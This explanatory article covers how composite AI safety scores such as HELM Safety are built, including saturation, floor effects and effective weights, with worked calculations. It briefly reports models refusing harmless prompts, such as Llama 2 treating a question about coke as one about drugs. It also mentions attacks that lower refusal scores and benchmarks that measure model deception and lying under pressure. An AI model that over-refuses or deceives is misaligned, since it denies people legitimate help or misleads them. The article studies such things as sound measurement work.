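# Benchmark saturation, floor effects and hidden weights in composite AI safety scores

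## What a composite safety score is and how it is calculated

A composite safety score is a single number that combines an AI model's results on several safety tests. Research groups publish such scores so that companies, regulators and the public can compare models without reading a separate result for every kind of harm. Each test in the score is called a criterion, and the score's builders choose a weight for each one. Usually they give all the criteria equal weight by taking a plain average.

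Composite scores are older than AI safety testing. International bodies have long used them to rank countries by innovation, development or competitiveness, and much of the thinking about composites comes from that work. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in one dimension, and it regards weights as value judgements, whatever method produces them. Most builders choose equal weights, which may only be because they had no grounds for choosing others.

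AI safety tests have problems even before anyone combines them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests that researchers run on many models) and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

### From prompts to a pass rate

In a safety test, testers send a model a fixed set of questions or requests, called prompts, and a judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The pass rate is the share of answers that the judge marks safe. A model that answers 98 out of 100 prompts safely has a pass rate of 0.98.

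Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) used this method in its simplest form in *SimpleSafetyTests*. They wrote 100 short prompts about suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse, all of which a model should refuse in nearly any application. They sent the prompts to 15 language models, once with a standing instruction to behave safely and once without. Three trained annotators read all 3,000 answers and agreed unanimously on 92% of them. Without the safety instruction, the share of unsafe answers ranged from zero for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 to 69% for Dolly v2. Vidgen and colleagues caution that a model with a perfect result may still have risks that the test did not find.

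Human annotation is slow and expensive, so most testers now use another AI model as the judge. Vidgen and colleagues compared five automated judges with their human labels. The best, a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the human labels on 89% of answers, compared with 72% for the widely used Perspective API. A pass rate therefore reflects the judge's errors as well as the model's behavior.

A model can pass a test like this by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checks for that behaviour with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It treated the question about coke as one about drugs. An early Mistral model refused almost none of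 the harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. A developer can easily improve a model's results on harmful requests by making it refuse more often, and only a test with harmless prompts will detect the needless refusals.

### HELM Safety

The main example of a composite in what follows is a collection of five tests from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, introduced it in November 2024 with results for 24 models. They wanted a standard set of public results, because developers were reporting safety tests unevenly or not at all. The five tests are:

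- BBQ, multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Each question appears once with too little context to settle it, when the right answer is "I don't know", and once with enough. The leaderboard's version has 999 questions, according to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* page.
- SimpleSafetyTests, the 100 plainly harmful prompts described above.
- HarmBench, requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation, chemical or biological harm and the like. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists 400 of them.
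- AnthropicRedTeam, prompts from conversations in which people deliberately tried to draw harmful replies out of a model. There are 995 in the leaderboard's version, as Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page records.
- XSTest, the 450 harmless and unsafe prompts of Röttger and colleagues.

BBQ has an answer key, so a program can score it. For the other four benchmarks, two AI judges (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) rate each answer, and HELM Safety uses the mean of their ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it often refused when given harmful material, and it graded only 73% of one batch of harmful answers.

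Each test is scored from 0 to 1, where higher means safer, and the composite is the unweighted mean of the five scores.

HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests to the model directly, without the 16 attack methods used in the original benchmark. When Kaiyom and colleagues applied one automated attack to nine models, HarmBench scores fell by about a quarter on average. A high HarmBench score on HELM Safety therefore indicates that a model refuses plain requests, but is much weaker evidence that it can resist a determined attacker.

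The mix of tests also favours models that refuse. A model that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would score 1.00 on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam. It would score about 0.44 on XSTest, where refusal is correct for 200 of the 450 prompts, and zero on BBQ, because it would never pick an answer. Its composite score would be 0.69.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved the following HELM Safety results on November 3, 2025. The last column is the composite score.

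| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
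| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

These models are no longer the newest, and the leaderboard will not add their successors. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM has accepted no new evaluations on its leaderboards since June 1, 2026. The six-model table is still a convenient example because it is small enough to check by hand.

### The Risk Index and the AI Safety Index

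The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, publishes a composite that runs in the opposite direction. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, and a lower number means a safer model. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, the six tests cover quite different behaviour:

- the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test, on whether a model answers hazardous expert questions about viruses;
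- Agent Red Teaming, on how well AI agents withstand attempts to subvert them;
- the miscalibration score from Humanity's Last Exam, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions;
- MASK, on whether pressure makes a model lie;
- Machiavelli, on deception in text-based games;
- TextQuests Harm, on needlessly harmful actions in text adventures.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average when the newsletter appeared, at 33.6. Because the index is a plain mean, a ten-point improvement in calibration offsets a ten-point worsening in resistance to attack. Both are scored from 0 to 100, but it is hard to see why a point on each should count equally. Every average implies an exchange rate between its criteria, meaning the ratio at which one makes up for another, even if its builders did not consider it.

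The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead relies on expert judgment to combine test scores with other evidence. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which range from safety frameworks to whistleblower protection. HELM Safety and the CAIS tests are two of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. Seven experts receive the scores in a grading sheet, along with evidence on topics such as privacy, watermarking and military use. Each expert then gives every company a letter grade for the domains in their field. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert may give HELM Safety a lot of weight while another ignores it.

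The institute averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade. If an expert weighed all nine Current Harms indicators equally, HELM Safety would make up one fifty-fourth of that expert's overall assessment. Outsiders can't work out the actual share because the individual grades are confidential. Expert grading is more opaque than averaging the indicators, but it lets an expert discount a number that looks wrong.

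In the 2026 sheet, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a BBQ score of 0.00 and a HELM Safety average of 0.87. That average matches the mean of the other four tests; including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Mistral's model has a BBQ score of 0.14, which does count towards its average of 0.67. BBQ offers three possible answers, so blind guessing would score about 0.33. Scores far below that probably mean that the scoring program could not read the model's answers, so they are weak evidence about prejudice. In the CAIS results on the same sheet, Alibaba's model has no result for Agent Red Teaming, and its average of 56.32 covers only the other five tests. Readers who see only the composites would think the models had been compared on the same basis.

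### The statistics

The rest of the subject needs a handful of statistical terms. The HarmBench column of the six-model table can illustrate most of them.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The six HarmBench scores add up to 4.08, so their mean is 0.68.

The variance measures how widely the scores scatter around the mean. To calculate it, take each model's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. GPT-5 lies 0.30 above the mean, which gives 0.09, and Grok 4 lies 0.28 below it, which gives about 0.078. Over all six models the average is 0.045. (Statisticians who treat the models as a sample from a larger group divide by five instead of six, and get a slightly larger figure.)

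The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the test scores. For HarmBench it is 0.213. A criterion's spread is the standard deviation of its scores across the models being compared.

Covariance extends the idea to two tests. It is calculated by multiplying each model's difference from the mean on one test by its difference from the mean on the other, then averaging the products. GPT-5 is above the mean on both HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and Grok 4 is below it on both, so each contributes a positive product. The covariance over the six models is 0.0046. Covariance is positive when models that score high on one test tend to score high on the other, and negative when they tend to score low on it.

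A z-score is the number of standard deviations a result lies above or below the mean. GPT-5's z-score on HarmBench is (0.98 − 0.68) / 0.213, or about 1.4. After this conversion, every test has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The OECD lists z-scores among several methods for putting indicators with different units, such as dollars and years of schooling, on a common scale. HELM Safety's five tests already share a scale, so z-scores aren't needed for that purpose.

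A test's nominal weight is its weight in the formula. In HELM Safety, each of the five tests has a nominal weight of 0.2, so GPT-5's composite is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.982.

The last term concerns luck. A test contains only some of the prompts that its writers could have chosen, and other prompts of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error then estimates how far the pass rate would typically stray from the true one. For a pass rate p on n independent prompts, with each answer marked simply right or wrong, the formula is

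standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 on HarmBench. With 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 0.024. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.60 to 0.70. Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.66 is inside that range, so the table doesn't show that it resists harmful requests better than Gemini does.

The formula gives only a first approximation of the standard error. It tends to overstate the error when judges give partial marks, as they do in some of HELM's tests. It can badly understate the error when prompts come in related groups. Miller found that allowing for these groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. BBQ is an obvious candidate for the same correction because it builds many questions from the same templates. The standard error also leaves out any mistakes by the judge.

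Each of the five tests in HELM Safety has a fixed nominal weight of one fifth in the composite score. A test's actual influence on the ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores on that test are, which changes with every new generation of models.

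## How scores bunch together at the top or bottom of a scale

A pass rate cannot rise above 1 or fall below 0. When models get close to either limit, their scores bunch together, even if the models differ as much as before. The remaining differences in score are small, and a larger share of them is due to luck. Both effects follow from a simple mathematical model of pass rates.

### The logistic curve

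Suppose every model has an underlying trait, t, such as how strongly it tends to refuse harmful requests. Testers can't observe t. They observe only the pass rate p, and statisticians commonly assume that a logistic curve connects the two:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the test, the trait level at which a model passes half the prompts. The number a determines how steeply the pass rate climbs as t increases. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

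On a test with a = 1, a one-unit increase in t raises a model's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.73. The same increase raises a pass rate of 0.97 only to 0.989, and a pass rate of 0.99 only to 0.996. On a test with 100 prompts, that last improvement amounts to less than one more prompt passed.

The curve is the basis of item response theory, a method AI researchers have borrowed from educational testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, an online introduction, explains that the method assigns each question a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A question that every model passes or every model fails is useless for comparing them. The most informative questions are close to the limit of what the models can manage.

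Stanford AIMS has fitted the simplest version, with a = 1 for every prompt, to the HarmBench answers of 81 models. It estimated one trait for each model and one difficulty for each prompt from 80% of the answers, then predicted the rest. Given one safe and one unsafe answer from the remaining 20%, the fit assigned the safe one a higher probability of safety about 92% of the time. The figure was 91% for BBQ and 90% for XSTest. One number per model and one per prompt are enough to predict most results. The check doesn't confirm the exact shape of the curve, because any other rising curve would put the answers in the same order.

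One of the 81 models had the same result on all 400 HarmBench requests, and no finite value of t fits that record. The same problem affects any perfect score, which shows that a model's trait is well above the test's difficulty but not how far above.

### Why real differences shrink faster than noise

The slope of the logistic curve at any point is a p(1 − p). It is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals a/4, and it approaches zero at both ends. If a group of models has typical pass rate p, and the standard deviation of their traits is SD(t), then the spread of their true pass rates is roughly

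real spread ≈ a p(1 − p) SD(t)

Sampling noise follows the formula for the standard error:

sampling noise = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The real spread in scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the typical pass rate, while the noise is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). Suppose a new generation of models raises p from 0.96 to 0.99. Then p(1 − p) drops from about 0.04 to 0.01, so the real spread shrinks to about a quarter while the noise shrinks only to about half.

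Reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences. To find it, square both quantities and call their ratio q:

q = a² p²(1 − p)² Var(t) ÷ [ p(1 − p) / n ] = n p(1 − p) a² Var(t)

reliability = q / (1 + q)

The table below shows this for a test with 100 prompts, a steepness of 1 and a trait standard deviation of 1.

| Typical pass rate | Real spread | Sampling noise | q | Reliability |
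|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 25 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

As the pass rate rises toward 100%, a test's reliability falls slowly at first. A test that models typically pass 90% of the time is still reliable, but at 99%, half of the variance in its scores comes from chance. A test that nearly every model fails is as unreliable as one that nearly every model passes, because p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, has the same value at 0.03 as at 0.97.

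These figures treat the curve as a straight line across the whole group of models, which is a poor approximation near the curve's ends. When the typical pass rate is 0.99, a model one standard deviation better than typical scores 0.996, but a model one standard deviation worse scores 0.973. If the traits follow a normal distribution, an exact calculation gives a real spread of 0.019 instead of 0.010, and a reliability of about 0.70 instead of 0.50. The correction hardly matters at a typical pass rate of 0.50. At 0.99, most of the extra variance comes from the weakest models, so a test near its ceiling can still identify a weak model but does little to separate the strongest ones.

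SimpleSafetyTests scores bunch near the top in the six-model table. Grok 4 scored 0.92 and the other five models scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Those five span three points, and five models with the same true pass rate of 0.99 would typically span about two points on 100 prompts by chance alone. The scores give some reason to think Grok 4 is worse than the rest, but almost no basis for ranking the other five. Scores on the same prompts varied far more between models in the original 2023 study.

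The derivation also holds SD(t) fixed. If some companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and others make little effort, SD(t) grows, and the scores can stay spread out even while the average rises. This may have happened on HarmBench, where the six models' scores still ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers often call a test saturated without defining the term precisely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

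Stagnation means that the leading models are stuck at similar scores below the ceiling. They may share a weakness that a new training method will remove, in which case the benchmark will separate models again. The benchmark may also be too noisy or contain faulty questions. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, because models can all outperform people and still differ measurably from one another.

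To compare many benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues turned the first condition into an index. They take the scores of the five best models and divide the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

When the gap is tiny compared with the error, R is close to zero and the index is close to 1. As the gap widens, the index falls quickly towards zero.

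The quantity m stands for the size of the test, and Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of questions, which has large consequences. They chose this deliberately because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions. With the full count, the largest ones would get very small standard errors and look unsaturated mainly because of their size.

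On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. With m = √500, or about 22, the standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. With the ordinary formula, where m = 500, the standard error is 0.7 points, R is 1.4 and the index is 0.14. The gap is still not statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which requires R to exceed 1.96, so a benchmark can have an index as low as 0.14 when its scores don't reliably rank the top models.

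Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They took most of them from the reports that major AI developers publish with their models, choosing benchmarks that had appeared in at least five reports and had recent public results. They added others to cover more languages and formats. Twenty-nine of the 60 scored at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

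They also checked how much the results depend on their choices. The next table shows the rank correlation between the original index and each alternative, where 1 would mean an identical order. It also shows the share of benchmarks that stayed in the same band when the scale is divided into five, from very low to very high.

| Change to the index | Rank correlation | Benchmarks in the same band |
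|---|---|---|
| Three top models instead of five | 0.92 | 48% |
| Ignore test size (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23% |
| Use the full number of questions (m = n) | 0.92 | 18% |

The benchmarks' bands are not stable, although their order is fairly stable and Akhtar and colleagues report that most changes were between neighbouring bands. Using the full number of questions reduces every standard error, which lowers every index, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably count as highly saturated. The "nearly half" figure depends on this particular index, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about benchmarks in general.

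Another limitation of the index concerns the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so a tightly grouped set of leaders always appears to have reached it. LiveBench, which its builders update regularly to stop models from memorising the answers, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, yet its top five models score around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this as stagnation in their discussion of the benchmark, but detecting it requires looking at the scores as well as the index.

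The 60 benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning or coding, and include none of HELM Safety's five tests. TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, is one of the few closely related to safety. Its index is 0.55, in the moderate band.

Applying the same formula to the six-model table, with m equal to the square root of the number of prompts, gives an index of 0.73 for SimpleSafetyTests, 0.67 for XSTest, about 0.3 for BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, and practically zero for HarmBench. These values compare the best five of six companies' models, and the best five on the whole leaderboard may well be closer together. If m is instead the full number of prompts, even SimpleSafetyTests drops to 0.05. Its scores are near the ceiling either way, but the choice of m changes the estimate of how much of a three-point gap could be due to chance.

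### How far safety tests have gone

Kaiyom and colleagues warned about saturation when they launched HELM Safety in 2024, and it was visible in the composite score by the next year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, most models released in 2024 and 2025 have a HELM Safety average between 0.90 and 0.98. Stanford HAI concludes that leading models are converging on a ceiling and that the tests may be too coarse to detect meaningful differences between them.

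The scores have not fully converged. In the report's chart, models from 2025 range from 0.84 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's best models. An average can also hide the remaining differences on individual benchmarks. In the six-model table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a composite of 0.91, well inside the crowded range, but it scored 0.65 on HarmBench and at least 0.96 on everything else.

Stanford AIMS marks all five HELM Safety tests as saturated in its catalogue of test data, which covers 81 models. The label fits the six-model table reasonably well for SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam, BBQ and XSTest, but less well for HarmBench, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92. That gap is about four standard errors on 400 prompts, and the other four models scored much lower.

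A "saturated" label may be right for the best models on a longer list, but it does not establish that the test has stopped affecting a composite's ranking. The ranking depends on the differences among all the models in the comparison. Five models could be tied at the top of HarmBench while a dozen others remain scattered below them, and the test would still have a large effect on the composite.

Anthropic's models have scored close to the ceiling on the company's own safety tests for some time. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety, states that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that violate the company's usage policy. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 99.78%. In *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called the test saturated at that point and argued that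 the real test was now how often the model refused harmless requests.

That measure is also close to its limit. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mowshowitz considered this an important deterioration but still acceptable, since the prompts were all on sensitive subjects. The rate for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the rate for Sonnet 4.5, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the two models are only 0.18 points apart.

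Newer models have not always scored higher. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for that model, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Although the drop is small, failures nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2% of harmful requests. On the logistic curve with a = 1, the drop amounts to about one unit of the underlying trait. The same loss would take a model in the middle of the scale from 0.50 to about 0.26.

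Anthropic changed some of the categories in its test for Mythos Preview, adding one on illegal drugs, so comparisons with earlier cards are only approximate. Still, if the margin of error remained at a few tenths of a point, as it was for Opus 4.1, a drop of 1.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. A test near its ceiling can still be informative if it has enough prompts, because q is proportional to the number of prompts. With a typical pass rate of 0.99, the approximate reliability is 0.50 for 100 prompts and 0.98 for 5,000.

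The 2026 cards for later models report similar results. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models on prompts related to its usage policy and very rarely refused harmless requests, although they did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic again described its rate of harmless responses as high. The September card for the 5.1 models was less favourable, reporting that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models had. Scores near a ceiling can still fall, and a reader who assumes that such a test is no longer informative could miss the change.

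These results compare Anthropic's models with one another on Anthropic's prompts. They can show whether Claude has improved, but not how Anthropic ranks against its competitors.

### Scores at the floor

One measure of disclosure, rather than of model behavior, shows a clear floor. The Openness Index, published by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, includes points for revealing the data used in a model's main phase of training. Stanford HAI reports that every model in the index scored zero on this part except K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think.

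With these zeros, the criterion cannot rank most of the models. All of its spread comes from the gap between two models and the others. If one more company published its training data, that company's score would change noticeably, while the rest would remain tied. Sampling noise has little to do with the zeros, because the scoring did not use a random sample of prompts.

Strict grading can also cause test scores to collect at the floor. Many tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) break each task into several checks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* includes REAL, a test in which agents complete tasks on copies of real websites. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every automatic check for the task, so an agent that does nearly everything right gets a zero, as does an agent that does nothing.

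Suppose a task has ten checks, and an agent passes each one with probability c, independently of the others. Its chance of passing the whole task is c¹⁰.

| Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 |

Agents that pass 60% and 70% of the individual checks differ substantially, but all-or-nothing grading leaves them about two points apart and close to zero. Agents that pass 95% and 99% would be hard to distinguish by individual checks on a small test, but all-or-nothing grading puts them 30 points apart. The rule shifts the range in which the test is sensitive towards stronger agents.

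Real checks are rarely independent. One mistake early in a task can cause several checks to fail together, and when failures are concentrated in fewer attempts, more attempts have none. The agent then passes more often than c¹⁰ suggests, and the floor effect is less severe. The same arithmetic would apply to a safety test that fails a model for any unsafe answer in a ten-turn conversation. If turns were independent, a model that answers safely 90% of the time on each turn would pass only about 35% of such conversations.

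Benchmark builders can choose other grading rules. In ProgramBench, from the same catalogue, agents rebuild a compiled program, and each attempt is scored by the fraction of behavioural tests it passes. OpenBioRQ, a set of unsolved biomedical questions, counts a question as solved if the answer meets at least half of the items on that question's checklist. Partial credit preserves differences among weak agents, but it can reward answers that would be unusable in practice. In safety tests, refusing half of a dangerous task may be no better than refusing none of it.

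Scores at the floor can reflect good or poor performance, depending on the direction of the scale. For example, if a benchmark measures the share of harmless requests a model refuses, zero is the best possible score, so models that do well bunch at the floor. Reversing the scale turns this floor into a ceiling without changing the spread or noise of the scores.

### A solved problem or a blunt test

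When models all score high with little spread, they may have mastered the behaviour, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect important differences that remain. In the first case, there is little left to compare, and it is reasonable for the test to have little influence on a ranking. Akhtar and colleagues therefore regard saturation as neutral. They argue that convergence near a benchmark's ceiling may be real progress if the benchmark is a valid measure of a clearly defined ability.

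Most leading models now refuse nearly all of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests, so the benchmark is arguably solved in a narrow sense, but 100 prompts are too few to establish that failures are rare. A model that fails 3% of such requests has about a 5% chance of passing all 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in 50 as well as one in 5,000. Over a million harmful requests, those rates would produce about 20,000 and 200 failures respectively.

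Good results on a test's own prompts also may not carry over to other conditions. Stanford HAI reports that most models rate "good" or "very good" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, but that nearly every system's score drops when testers deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. AILuminate also sorts models into only five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", so two models with measurably different rates of unsafe answers can get the same grade, even when neither is close to the top of the scale.

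High scores can also come from memorisation. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, a model may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues record this problem, called contamination, for MATH-500. They found documented faults, including contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous questions, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. The faulty benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9. Researchers have had longer to find faults in older benchmarks, and developers have had longer to train models for those benchmarks, so the comparison does not show that the faults caused the saturation.

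Errors in grading can also create a ceiling below 1.00. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, contains tests that reject correct solutions. A model can't get full marks on such a benchmark by writing better code. Safety tests have the same weakness when an AI judge marks the answers. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model will average 0.98. Several excellent models might then score just below that level, and the gap between 0.98 and 1.00 would look like room for improvement even though the judge's mistakes caused it.

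Reading the failed answers is the most direct way to tell these cases apart. If the remaining failures are mostly safe answers that the judge misread, the models have reached the test's real ceiling. If they are mostly harmful answers, the problem isn't solved, even if the scores are close together.

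## Raw averages, where a saturated test stops counting

A test affects how models rank in an average only through the differences in their scores on that test. If every model scored 0.98 on a test worth one fifth of the composite, the test would add 0.196 to each total, and the ranking would be the same without it. A saturated test comes close to this case, and its effective weight measures how close.

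### Effective weight

Write S for the composite, x_j for the models' scores on criterion j, and w_j for that criterion's nominal weight. The effective weight of criterion j is

effective weight = w_j Cov(x_j, S) / Var(S)

The effective weights of all the criteria add up to one. S is the sum of the weighted scores, and its covariance with itself is its variance, so the variance splits into one term for each criterion:

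Var(S) = Cov(S, S) = w₁ Cov(x₁, S) + w₂ Cov(x₂, S) + … + w_k Cov(x_k, S)

Dividing both sides by Var(S) leaves 1 on the left and the effective weights on the right.

Each term splits further:

w_j Cov(x_j, S) = w_j² Var(x_j) + the sum of w_j w_i Cov(x_j, x_i) over every other criterion i

The Var(x_j) term comes from the criterion's own spread, and the rest comes from its tendency to rise and fall with the other criteria. If saturation squeezes a test's scores into half their former range, the Var(x_j) term drops to a quarter of its former size and the rest drops to half, so the test's influence shrinks faster than its spread.

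An effective weight can also be negative, when the models that do well on a criterion tend to have low composite scores. "Share of the variance" is therefore a slightly loose description.

The idea of effective weights is much older than AI safety scores. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, credit it to Stanley and Wang's 1968 research on psychological testing. Exam researchers often call it "achieved weight". Adams and Murphy (1982), in *The achieved weights of examination components*, observed that the parts of an exam rarely contribute equally to its results. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, made a similar point about composites in general.

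Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants to give publications, teaching and administrative work equal weight, and so rates staff by a plain average of the three. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, and publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications then have an effective weight of seven ninths, or 78%, and teaching and administration have one ninth each, so the dean's ranking is close to a ranking by publications. (The paper prints a squared correlation of 0.016 for teaching and for administration, but its formula gives 0.111.)

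School exams provide real cases. Stringer (2014), in *The Achieved Weightings of Assessment Objectives as a Source of Validity Evidence*, analysed the exam board AQA's GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams in England. AQA intended the listening and reading papers in GCSE French to count for 20% each. Among 23,432 candidates who took the easier version of both papers, the achieved weights were 11.3% and 10.7%. Among 50,064 who took the harder version, they were 19.5% and 20.5%. Stringer explains that questions candidates find very easy or very hard can bunch their marks together and so affect the final order less than intended. The easier papers also cap the marks available, which may have narrowed the range further.

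### The calculation for six models

The table below repeats the HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025. It also shows each composite score to three decimals and its distance from the average composite, 0.913.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Composite | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 | +0.0693 |
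| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 | +0.0573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 | +0.0013 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 | −0.0067 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 | −0.0467 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 | −0.0747 |

For HarmBench, the calculation goes as follows:

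1. Subtract the HarmBench mean, 0.68, from each score. In table order, this gives 0.30, 0.24, −0.03, −0.02, −0.21 and −0.28.
2. Multiply each result by the same model's distance in the last column. The products are 0.0208, 0.0138, −0.00004, 0.0001, 0.0098 and 0.0209.
3. Average the products. They add up to 0.0654, so the covariance of HarmBench with the composite is 0.0109.
4. Square the distances in the last column and average the squares. The variance of the composite is 0.00265.
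5. Multiply the covariance by the nominal weight and divide by the variance: 0.2 × 0.0109 / 0.00265 = 0.82.

Dividing by five instead of six, as some statisticians would, changes the covariance and the variance by the same factor, so the result stays the same. The same steps for the other tests give the figures below. The last column shows how much of each effective weight comes from the test's own spread.

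| Test | Nominal weight | Spread | Correlation with composite | Effective weight | Part from own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 0.213 | 0.995 | 82.2% | 68.3% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 0.027 | 0.82 | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| BBQ | 20% | 0.020 | 0.59 | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 0.015 | 0.70 | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

HarmBench makes up 20% of the formula but accounts for 82% of the variance, about four times its nominal weight. The other four tests together account for the remaining 18%. HarmBench's achieved weight is therefore 62 percentage points above its intended weight. In the exam analysis, Stringer flagged any skill for which the two differed by more than one point.

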